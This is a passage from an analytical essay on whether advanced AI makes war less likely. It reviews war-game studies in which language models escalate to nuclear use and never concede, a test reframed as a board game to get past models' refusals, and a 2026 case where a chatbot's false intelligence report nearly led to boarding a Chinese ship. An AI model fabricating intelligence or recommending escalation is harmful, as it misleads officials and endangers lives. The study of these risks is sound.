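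Engineers could test the technical part of the claim now. Two teams that do not trust each other would jointly build an inspection system for a working data centre. A third team would sometimes run forbidden training there and sometimes only permitted work. The experiment would measure how many violations the system caught, how often it flagged permitted work as a violation, and how much each team could learn about the other's secrets. If every version that caught most violations also revealed the teams' secrets, Coe and Vaynman's trade-off would hold for AI inspectors too.

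Only a real case can test the political half. Good evidence that agreements can hold would be if a power that expected to gain a large lead in AI accepted inspections able to expose a breakout, and its rival then cut back preparations for sabotage or attack. If the rival kept preparing even though the inspections were working, that would show it did not see them as a substitute for the missing commitment. Peace without any treaty would be harder to interpret, because it could mean that nobody expected AI to shift the balance quickly enough to justify a war.

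## How AI systems behave as advisers in simulated and real crises

A government that fears a rival's lead in AI might ask an AI system whether to attack while it still can. Several of the arguments that AI favours peace assume the system's advice would be calmer and more accurate than a person's. Most of the evidence comes from war games in which large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, make the decisions. A real case comes from 2026, when American forces nearly intercepted a Chinese ship.

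### War games in 2024

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises two early studies. Rivera and colleagues put language models in charge of invented countries and found that most escalated, suddenly and with no reliable pattern. Some entered arms races that in rare cases ended in nuclear use. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a US-China crisis scenario that offered no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario altered their choices.

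The models in both studies are now obsolete, so the results are weak evidence about current systems. But comparing models with experts in the same crisis is still the fairest way to find out whether AI would give calmer advice than people.

### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London used newer models and a much longer game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, a model predicted its opponent's next move, announced its intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program imitated an accident by replacing a chosen action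 with a more violent one, and only the side responsible knew it was accidental.

In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached tactical nuclear use, meaning limited strikes, usually on military targets. The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself. The table shows the share of its games in which each model reached each level of escalation.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use or beyond | Threat of strategic nuclear strikes or beyond | All-out nuclear war |
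|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

These figures may overstate how often the models fired nuclear weapons. Payne ranks a threat to destroy the enemy's homeland above a limited strike, so a model that only made the threat counts as having passed the tactical level. GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war. It chose a final warning in one game and a wider campaign of limited strikes in another, and the accident rule turned both into all-out war. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once.

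The absence of concessions is a bigger problem for the claim that AI favours peace. Eight of the available actions were concessions, ranging from minimal ones to complete surrender, and no model ever chose one, even when losing badly. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time. In the bargaining model of war, a weaker side keeps the peace by conceding something, so an adviser that never suggests concessions could miss a deal that both governments would prefer to war.

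The models' forecasts were fairly good until the situation changed. In games without a deadline, Claude's predictions of its opponent's next move were off by an average of 85 points on an escalation scale that ended at 1,000 for all-out war. GPT-5.2 was usually restrained in those games and lost all four that it played against other models. When a scenario set a deadline, its typical peak on the scale rose from 175 to 900, and it won three-quarters of its games. In one 12-turn game, Claude was far ahead on turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint for weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

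Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from other differences between the scenarios. Still, forecasts based on an opponent's past behaviour will be least reliable when the opponent becomes desperate, which is when a government most needs them. Shared forecasts like those Kreps proposes would have the same weakness.

### Evidence of restraint

Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and Scale AI, found much less nuclear use. They tested eight American and Chinese models on 151 scenarios, 76 about crises and the rest about the spread and control of nuclear weapons. In a crisis, the model could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using either conventional or nuclear force. The researchers varied the country and the wording and asked each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

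Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers about crises, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were far more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended no escalation 58 per cent of the time, more than any other model, but it also recommended nuclear use most often.

Models that showed restraint in a crisis were not always cooperative in diplomacy. Gemini declined to cooperate with arms control in 69 per cent of its answers, and Claude declined more often than five of the other seven models. This was partly because the format forced models to choose between cooperating and refusing. In a small follow-up test that let models reject both options, 14 of 24 answers did so and proposed cooperation with conditions instead, which is closer to what a human diplomat might suggest.

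The advice also varied between runs. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the crisis questions, and on 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who wanted support for a nuclear threat could therefore ask again. If a model recommends such a threat 20 per cent of the time, asking five times gives a 67 per cent chance of getting that advice at least once.

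The advice also depended on which country the models were advising. In otherwise identical situations, they recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31 per cent of answers for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues note that this gap may reflect real differences in strategy. Many of the answers for China, for instance, mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. But the gap also means that two rivals could consult the same model and get quite different advice.

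A calm adviser may help only if both sides have one. In one of Payne's scenarios, about the credibility of an alliance, two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signals such as alerts. In the same scenario, a 16-turn game between Claude and Gemini escalated to threats of strategic strikes. One game of each kind is weak evidence, but GPT-5.2's losses to more aggressive models suggest that a government with a restrained adviser could keep losing territory, which would give it good reason to replace the adviser.

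### Changing the advice with instructions

If a model's advice depends on its instructions, governments might be able to make that advice more restrained. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models on a single decision. The model advises Alpha, which has nuclear weapons, in the last round of a game against Beta, which has none. Launching a nuclear strike always wins the game, and Beta cannot retaliate. The prompt doesn't mention civilians or ethics, and it tells the model that its leaders expect it to win.

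Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched less often when Touchent translated the prompt into Japanese. He also tried telling the model which language to reason in. The table shows how often the model launched when Alpha was already certain to win without a launch. Each figure is based on 30 runs.

| Language of the prompt | No instruction about reasoning | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Japanese |
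|---|---|---|---|
| English | 40% | 93% | 37% |
| Japanese | 0% | 80% | 7% |

With an English prompt and no added instruction, the model's launch rate was 40 per cent. Telling it to reason in Japanese lowered the rate only to 37 per cent, while telling it to write out its analysis in English raised it to 93 per cent. Touchent emphasises the gap between the Japanese and English results, but most of that gap came from the English instruction. Asking for careful written reasoning, which sounds like a safeguard, could therefore make the advice more aggressive.

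The effect was also not general, since five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs whatever the language. A more direct test would be to tell a model to weigh civilian deaths or look for a compromise. Even if that worked, the government that gave the instruction could remove it in a crisis or tell the model to be tougher.

### What the games can show

GPT-5.2 took part in all three of these recent studies, and its results show how much depends on the set-up.

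| Study | Task | How often GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a country for up to 40 turns | 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | Lead a country until a fixed final turn | 100% of games |
| Touchent | Make one move in a game that a launch always wins | 93–100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five responses to a crisis | Under 2% of answers |

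Some of the difference arises because one study counted games and another counted single answers. A model with a 2 per cent chance of choosing nuclear use on each turn would do so at least once in about a third of 20-turn games. A third is still far below 100 per cent, so the deadlines, roles and rules must also have mattered. No single figure from these games can be treated as the probability that a model would recommend nuclear use in a real crisis.

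Payne describes his scenarios as deliberately artificial. In some prompts he told a model that its opportunity might not come again, and he gave one of the two leaders a reputation for being unpredictable, so a model that behaved recklessly may have been playing its part well. A model that lost territory lost the game, but the winner faced no penalty for the deaths in a nuclear war. Touchent presented his test as a board game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer direct questions about launching a nuclear strike.

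People who play war games also know that nobody will die, so it would be unfair to compare the models' behaviour in a game with the restraint of real leaders since 1945. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had human players make the same choices, and newer models have replaced the ones they tested. But the games show that the same model can be restrained in one setting and extremely aggressive in another, so a government could not rely on a few reassuring tests before using it as an adviser.

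### The Chinese ship

Researchers gave the models the facts in the war games, but in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an AI system got them wrong. Lillis and Cohen (2026) made the incident public that September in a CNN article, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes an analyst at a special operations command who asked a chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

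American forces began preparing to intercept the ship, according to a CNN story quoted at length in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Two sources told CNN that armed personnel were getting ready to board, and one of them and a third source said that military aircraft were in the air. Just before the operation was due to begin, officials looked more closely at the report and discovered that AI had been used and that the report was wrong about the cargo. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits the analyst with finding the error, but CNN credits the officials.

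The account comes entirely from four anonymous sources. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately comment.

American forces came very close to boarding the ship, but it is much less clear how close the two countries came to war. War would still have required China to respond with force, and both governments would have had chances to stop. Intelligence agencies have also made this kind of mistake without AI. In 1993 the United States insisted that a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, but an inspection found none.

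In 2026, AI seems to have made it quick to turn a guess into an official-looking document. The analyst's second use of the chatbot may have mattered as much as the first, because readers could not tell from the familiar format that a chatbot had identified the cargo. The Pentagon's principles require military AI to be traceable, but CNN found that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different systems and safety procedures, with no common standard for checking AI output. A January 2026 strategy aims to give leading AI models to all three million of the Pentagon's military and civilian personnel.

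### Overreliance and responsibility

Toni Erskine and Steven Miller had warned about this kind of problem in January 2026 in *Computer says, "war"*, their introduction to a collection of articles called "AI and the Decision to Go to War". They expect existing AI to influence decisions to go to war in two ways. Automated defences could respond to an attack so fast that a machine in effect starts the war, or AI could give predictions and recommendations to leaders who still make the final choice. The false report about the ship is an example of the second, since people made every decision after the chatbot answered.

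Their main worry about advice is automation bias, people's tendency to trust and follow what a computer produces. They think language models make it worse because fluent answers make the system seem to have thought about the question and to care about the truth. In their view, these systems always make things up and are sometimes correct by chance.

That description understates how reliable the models can be. Researchers can measure how often a model is right without knowing what goes on inside it, and the best models now forecast many political events well. But deference can become more dangerous as the systems improve. Suppose 5 per cent of AI reports are wrong, and officials check every report and catch nine errors in ten. They then miss errors in 0.5 per cent of reports. If a better system is wrong only 1 per cent of the time, but officials come to trust it and check just one report in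 five, with the same success at catching errors, the figure rises to about 0.8 per cent.

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. People in control can still act on a false report, as the ship incident shows. Their control is useful only if they have the time, information and inclination to question what they read.

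Erskine and Miller also fear that leaders will excuse themselves by treating AI as if it could bear responsibility for a decision. They argue that it cannot, so the people who ask for its advice and act on it remain responsible. Such excuses could also make war more likely, because a leader who could blame a failed war on a machine would have less to lose by starting one.

### An experiment with human decision-makers

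To find out whether AI advice lowers the risk of war, researchers would have to study the people who receive it. Jensen and colleagues recommend collecting experts' answers to their scenarios and studying how people and models work together. A stronger test would be a randomised experiment in which experienced officials play two rival governments in the same crisis. Both sides would have human analysts in every game, and neither side, one side or both would also have an AI adviser.

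Some games should include a real threat and others a false report like the one about the ship, because an adviser that always recommended waiting would look excellent if every alarm were false. The researchers would record each side's estimates of its chances before and after the advice, how often the players recognized the false reports, and whether war broke out. The scoring should deduct points for war, even from the winner, so that players have a reason to compromise.

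Such an experiment would have to be large. If war broke out in 20 per cent of the games without AI, detecting a fall to 10 per cent would take about 200 games with AI and 200 without for each comparison. With one official on each side, those 400 games would have 800 places to fill, although the same people could play more than once. The researchers would also have to repeat at least part of the experiment whenever a government adopted a new model or changed its instructions.

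If war became rarer in simulated crises when both sides had AI advisers, and the players recognised real threats just as often, that would be good evidence that advanced AI would make war less likely. If war became rarer only because one side kept giving way, governments would probably not keep using the adviser. If officials believed false reports more often when they came from AI, better judgement in the rest of the crisis might not make up for it.

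## How earlier predictions that technology would end war turned out

Since at least the 1850s, people have predicted that one invention or another would make war impossible or pointless. They usually expected this to happen through more contact between peoples, better information, more trade, or weapons too terrible to use. Most of the arguments about AI rely on similar mechanisms, so the record of these earlier predictions offers a rough test of those arguments.

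### The Atlantic telegraph

In August 1858, a cable between Ireland and Newfoundland carried the first telegraph messages across the Atlantic. Field's *The Story of the Atlantic Telegraph* reports that preachers all over the United States asked whether the time had come when nations would no longer go to war. Times Higher Education's *19th-century cyberspace* explains that people thought instantaneous communication would make misunderstanding impossible.

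President James Buchanan was more careful. In a message to Queen Victoria, which The Spectator printed that month, he hoped the cable would be "a bond of perpetual peace and friendship" between their countries. He also asked all Christian nations to treat it as neutral even in wartime, so he evidently expected wars to continue.

The 1858 transatlantic telegraph cable failed within weeks, and a lasting one did not open until 1866. Britain and the United States have not fought each other since, but they had already been at peace since 1815, so the telegraph explains little of that peace. The War of 1812 is better evidence that faster messages could help prevent war. Two days before Congress declared war, the British government had announced that it would suspend the trade restrictions that were a main American grievance, but the news was still crossing the Atlantic when Congress acted.

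Faster messages could also help start a war. In 1870 the Prussian minister Otto von Bismarck received a telegram from Ems about the king's meeting with the French ambassador. He shortened it so that it read like an insult and gave it to the newspapers. France declared war six days later. TheArticle's *How telegraphy reshaped international politics* gives the telegram a significant role in starting the war. In July 1914 the German emperor and the Russian tsar, who were cousins, exchanged personal telegrams until the day Germany declared war on Russia. They understood each other's demands well enough, but neither would give way.

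Nickles argues in *Under the Wire* that quicker disputes led statesmen to make more emotional decisions and gave an angry public more influence. One of his cases is the Trent affair of 1861, when an American warship seized two Confederate envoys from a British mail steamer. The first transatlantic cable had stopped working by then, so the news took almost three weeks to reach London, and the delays gave both governments time to calm down.

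Cost limited these effects for a while. A coded telegram to France in 1866 cost the State Department $19,540.50, three times the secretary of state's annual salary, according to the CIA's review of *Under the Wire*. Buchanan had hoped that cables would be neutral, but Britain cut Germany's Atlantic cables within hours of entering the First World War.

### Nobel and Bloch on firepower

Alfred Nobel, the inventor of dynamite, supposedly believed that his explosives would end war. The story comes from a remark in *Memoirs of Bertha von Suttner* (1910), by the Austrian peace campaigner who was his friend. She recalled that when she teased him about his factories, during a conversation in Zurich in 1892, he replied that they might end war sooner than her congresses would. Once two army corps could destroy each other in a second, he said, civilised nations would "recoil with horror and disband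 their troops". The Nobel Peace Center's *The Woman Behind the Nobel Peace Prize* gives a longer version of the remark and places it in a letter instead.

Nobel was predicting the effect of a future weapon, and he qualified his prediction with "perhaps". The explosives of 1914 killed enormous numbers of people but could not destroy an army corps in a second, so the First World War did not test his prediction. He also didn't rely on terror alone to prevent war. In January 1893 he wrote to von Suttner that war would become impossible if all states agreed to turn against the first aggressor. He thought Europe had about thirty years to reform before it relapsed into barbarism.

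Ivan Bloch, a banker and railway builder from Russian Poland, made a much more detailed case in a six-volume study published in 1898. According to *The Great War* (2016), an article in the bulletin of the German Historical Institute London, he argued that defenders in deep trenches, behind barbed wire and machine guns, would always have the advantage. An 1899 review in The Spectator reported his estimate that the rifle then in use was five times as deadly as the French rifle of 1870, and that the next one would be forty times as effective.

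Bloch argued that a war between great powers could no longer bring a victory worth having. He did not deny that governments could start one, but he expected it to be a long war of attrition decided by exhaustion. He is known for saying that war was impossible partly because his English editor, the journalist W. T. Stead, chose the title *Is War Now Impossible?* In a preface quoted on a page about Bloch's *Modern weapons and modern war* (1900), Stead called the original title, "The Future of War", a mistake because Bloch's thesis was that there was no war to come.

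Bloch's prediction described the Western Front remarkably well, and exhaustion did bring down Russia in 1917 and Germany in 1918. But he wrongly expected governments to act on the danger. Most went to war in 1914 expecting a quick victory, and when the stalemate came they fought on for four years.

The territory example shows how his argument can fail when the two sides have false expectations. If A's true chance of winning is 0.6 and war would really do damage of 40 to each side, both prefer any division that gives A between 20 and 100 to fighting. But suppose each side expects damage of only 5, A puts its chance of winning at 0.7, and B puts A's chance at 0.5. A will then insist on at least 65, and B will concede no more than 55. No division satisfies both, so they fight, and they learn the true damage only after the war has begun.

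Even if governments had foreseen the trench warfare of the First World War, they might still have fought, because this knowledge would not have eased German fears of Russia's growing strength. Once millions had died, governments also found it hard to accept terms they could have had in 1914.

### Angell on the profits of conquest

The British journalist Norman Angell argued in *The Great Illusion* that a conqueror could not seize a modern country's wealth, because much of it consisted of credit that the conquest would destroy, and the conqueror's own economy depended on the same credit. World Peace Foundation's *The Great Illusion 114 Years On* points out that he called war irrational. Many people wrongly remember him for saying, just before the First World War, that trade had made war impossible.

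When the First Balkan War broke out in 1912, critics used it against Angell, and he replied that year in *Peace Theories and the Balkan War*. In the preface to the fourth American edition of his main book, he explained that he had added an appendix to answer the critics.

The First World War was unprofitable, which supported much of Norman Angell's argument that conquest does not pay. The London Stock Exchange closed before Britain entered the war and stayed shut for five months. In 1921 the victors set Germany's reparations at 132 billion gold marks, but they received only about 20 billion before payments ended. Angell did overstate his case, since ruthless occupiers have extracted a good deal from industrial countries.

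Angell's argument was weakest on why governments fight. Showing that conquest is unprofitable will restrain a government only if it was fighting for profit and believes the calculation. Austria-Hungary feared for its survival as a multinational empire, and Germany feared a stronger Russia. Either government could have agreed with everything he wrote about credit and still gone to war. Modern research finds that some kinds of trade reduce conflict, so his argument may have had some merit.

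### The Wrights and Marconi

Orville Wright wrote in a June 1917 letter, reprinted in Smithsonian Education's *The Wrights Write*, that he and his brother had thought aircraft would make further wars practically impossible. They expected governments to see that surprise attacks could not succeed, and they believed no country would attack another of equal size if it could win only by wearing its enemy down. The French Peace Society gave the brothers medals for their invention.

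Orville's letter is a recollection, and the brothers also wanted to sell aircraft to armies. In a 1905 letter, *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, Wilbur said they were ready to supply a machine "for use in war at once". Orville's account could still be true, because aircraft could prevent surprise only if armies had them.

The Wright brothers were largely right that aircraft would let each side see what the other was doing. In September 1914 Allied airmen saw the German army turn to pass east of Paris, which helped the French and British stop it at the Marne. In 1917 Orville wrote that neither side could win because each knew exactly what the other was doing. This knowledge was supposed to deter war, but it had only prolonged this one, and he expected the fighting to last for years unless conditions changed.

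He still held this view that April, when, according to HistoryNet, he told Harper's Magazine that aircraft would tend to make war impossible. Later research found that countries with reconnaissance satellites suffered fewer attacks, which suggests that he was partly right about surprise. Aircraft also seem to have helped peace through trade, which the letter did not mention. Cheaper air transport increased trade, and the countries that gained most from it had fewer conflicts.

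In 1912, Guglielmo Marconi predicted that the wireless era would make war impossible by making it ridiculous. Of the earlier predictions, this is the one people most often misread. Tom Vanderbilt, quoted in Afflictor's *The Coming Of The Wireless Era Will Make War Impossible*, compares it with later hopes for the internet. But the full interview, *Marconi's Plans for the World* (Narodny, 1912), contains no argument that better communication would bring peace.

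Marconi used "the wireless era" to mean a time when radio waves would carry power, heat and light to every home and fertilise the fields. He imagined Niagara sending out 150 million horsepower, many times what the falls could produce. Governments would own the power sources, and people would be free of many economic burdens. If he had a mechanism in mind, it was abundance, but he never explained why abundance would make war ridiculous. He also listed military purposes among the possible uses of the waves. Wireless power on this scale never arrived, so his claim that it would make war ridiculous was never tested.

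### The internet and McDonald's

In the 1990s people hoped the internet would bring peace, as they had once hoped the telegraph would. CNN reported in November 1997 that Nicholas Negroponte, head of the MIT Media Lab, expected the internet to bring world peace. He said that in twenty years, children who could reach other countries with a click would not know what nationalism was.

Seventeen years later Russia annexed Crimea, and in 2022 it invaded the rest of Ukraine. Millions of people on both sides were online, could read each other's language and had relatives across the border. This contact did not give ordinary Russians any say in the decision to invade. The Russian government could also restrict the contact, and it blocked Facebook within days of the invasion.

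In 1996 the New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman observed, partly in jest, that no two countries had fought each other once both had a McDonald's. He attributed this to prosperity. A country that could support the chain had a large middle class, and he thought middle-class people would rather queue for burgers than fight.

Friedman repeated his theory that countries with McDonald's don't fight each other in *The Lexus and the Olive Tree* in 1999. That spring NATO bombed Yugoslavia, where McDonald's had opened in 1988, and crowds in Belgrade wrecked the chain's restaurants. The United States had also invaded Panama in 1989, when both countries had McDonald's. In 2005 Friedman proposed a stricter version, in which countries that belonged to the same major supply chain would not fight each other. This version gave a better reason for restraint, because breaking a supply chain costs more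 than losing a restaurant.

The absence of wars between countries with a McDonald's was weak evidence even before there was an exception. Few countries had had a McDonald's for long, and most pairs of them were too far apart or too friendly to fight anyway. Both Russia and Ukraine had the restaurants when Russia invaded. McDonald's then closed about 850 restaurants in Russia and sold the business.

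### How much the failures should count

The failure of all eight predictions is only weak evidence that a ninth would fail, because people repeat these predictions precisely because they failed, and would be less likely to repeat ones that came true.

A list of eight famous failed predictions that technology would end war is quite compatible with a respectable success rate, because failures may be more likely to become famous. Suppose a fifth of all such predictions come true, but a failed one is five times as likely to become famous. About 95 per cent of the famous ones would then be failures, and the chance that any eight of them had all failed would be 68 per cent. Without that bias, the chance would be only 17 per cent.

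The eight predictions are also not independent or equally relevant. Four of them (Nobel, Bloch, Angell and the Wrights) owe their reputation to one war, the First World War. Nobel's weapon and Marconi's wireless power did not exist in 1914, so that war could not test those two predictions. Most of the eight were also much bolder than the claim that advanced AI would make war less likely. A single war refutes a prediction that war will end, but a technology could make war a third less likely and many wars would still happen.

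Bloch, Angell and the Wrights all found a good reason for governments not to fight and assumed that governments would notice it in time. Their cases count against this reasoning, and similar assumptions about AI deserve suspicion, especially when they come from people with something to sell. Nobel, Marconi and the Wrights all had a commercial interest in the inventions they praised, as AI companies do now.

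### Whether war has declined

If war had become much rarer since 1945, some of the mechanisms behind the old predictions might have worked, but later than people expected. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that almost every kind of violence has declined over history. The great powers have not fought each other directly since the Korean War ended in 1953. Pinker attributes the long peace mainly to democracy, trade, international organisations and a growing revulsion against war.

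The political scientist Bear Braumoeller disagreed in *Only the Dead* (2019). A simple count of wars can mislead, because the number of states has changed and most pairs of states have little to fight about. He therefore measured how often states used force relative to their opportunities to do so. He found that, leaving aside the world wars, this rate rose over most of the past two centuries and fell only after the Cold War.

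Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist, asked in 2018 whether the quiet period since 1945 could be luck. Using data on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, he built models in which the underlying risk of war never changed. These models often produced both a cluster of huge wars like that of 1914 to 1945 and a long calm like the one that followed. He estimated that the post-war pattern would have to last for at least 100 to 140 years after 2003 to count as a statistically significant trend.

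The record is too short to tell whether the risk changed, so Clauset's result does not show that it stayed the same. If great-power wars used to begin once every 40 years on average, a gap as long as the one from 1953 to 2026 would happen by chance about 16 per cent of the time. If they used to begin every 25 years, the figure would be about 5 per cent. There have been too few of these wars for historians to choose confidently between the two rates.

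The same difficulty will apply to AI. Suppose AI cut the risk from one great-power war every 40 years to one every 80. The chance of 80 years without such a war would then be 37 per cent, compared with 14 per cent if AI had made no difference. Even 80 years of peace would therefore be fairly weak evidence that AI had reduced the risk.

### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the best candidate for a technology that did reduce war between great powers. They came close to the weapon that Nobel imagined, although nations did not disband their troops as he expected. George Orwell made a better prediction in October 1945, when he wrote that the atomic bomb was likely to end large-scale wars but bring an indefinite "peace that is no peace". Lists of predictions about technology and war rarely include Orwell's, which is one way they mislead.

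Nuclear deterrence avoids the weakness in Bloch's argument. If the prize is worth 100 and war would inflict losses of 40 on each side, both sides could still be too optimistic about winning to agree on a deal. If retaliation would inflict losses of 1,000 on each side, neither could gain by fighting even if it were certain to win. Leaders could also understand the danger without reading six volumes, because they had seen photographs of Hiroshima and knew that they and their families could die on the first day.

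The evidence that nuclear weapons prevent war is less clear than this reasoning suggests. John Mueller, a political scientist, argued in 1988 that the memory of the Second World War and the superpowers' satisfaction with what they had would have kept the peace even without nuclear weapons. Pinker is sceptical too, partly because states without nuclear weapons have attacked states that had them, as Argentina did when it seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982. India and Pakistan fought a limited war in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons.

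Statistical studies have not settled whether nuclear weapons make war less likely. Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller noted in 2015 that earlier work implied two nuclear-armed states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war. Using methods better suited to such rare events, they found no significant difference. There are so few pairs of nuclear states, however, that a large effect could easily go undetected. Some effect seems likely, since the two superpowers went through repeated crises during the Cold War without going to war with each other directly.

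### What advanced AI might change

The table compares each of the main arguments about AI with its closest predecessor.

| Argument about AI | Closest predecessor | What could be different |
|---|---|---|
| Abundance | Marconi's wireless power | AI may actually produce the plenty |
| Better information | The telegraph and the Wrights' aircraft | AI could estimate who would win as well as report what armies are doing |
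| AI negotiators | The telegraph, in part | Programs might be able to make binding promises |
| Trade | Angell's credit and Friedman's middle class | Very little, and automation may reduce dependence |
| Stronger defences | Bloch's trenches | Governments could learn from simulations and other countries' wars |

The last difference is smaller than it looks. European armies could have learned about trench warfare from the American Civil War and the Russo-Japanese War. Several sent observers to the Russo-Japanese War who saw the heavy losses, but many of them concluded that determined troops could still win by attacking. A government that wants to believe in a quick victory can dismiss a simulation even more easily than a real battle.

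AI also lacks the visible effects that made nuclear weapons so persuasive, since nobody can see an advantage in planning or software as plainly as a destroyed city. In this respect, military AI resembles the machine gun and the railway, whose effects governments misjudged until they had fought a large war with them.

AI could differ most from earlier technologies by changing who decides whether to go to war. The telegraph, the aircraft and the internet changed what leaders knew, but left the same kind of people in charge, with the same fears and ambitions. An AI system might refuse to plan an unprovoked attack, or two governments might hand part of a decision to programs that can verify each other's promises. Such arrangements might solve the commitment problem behind preventive war, which better communication never did.

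An AI system would change little if leaders could still overrule or replace it in a crisis. The old objection to Bloch and Angell would still apply, because peace would depend on leaders accepting advice they did not want to hear. If leaders gave up the power to overrule or replace the system, history would be a poor guide to what came next. The system might act more calmly than people, or it might never offer a concession, like the models in some simulated crises.
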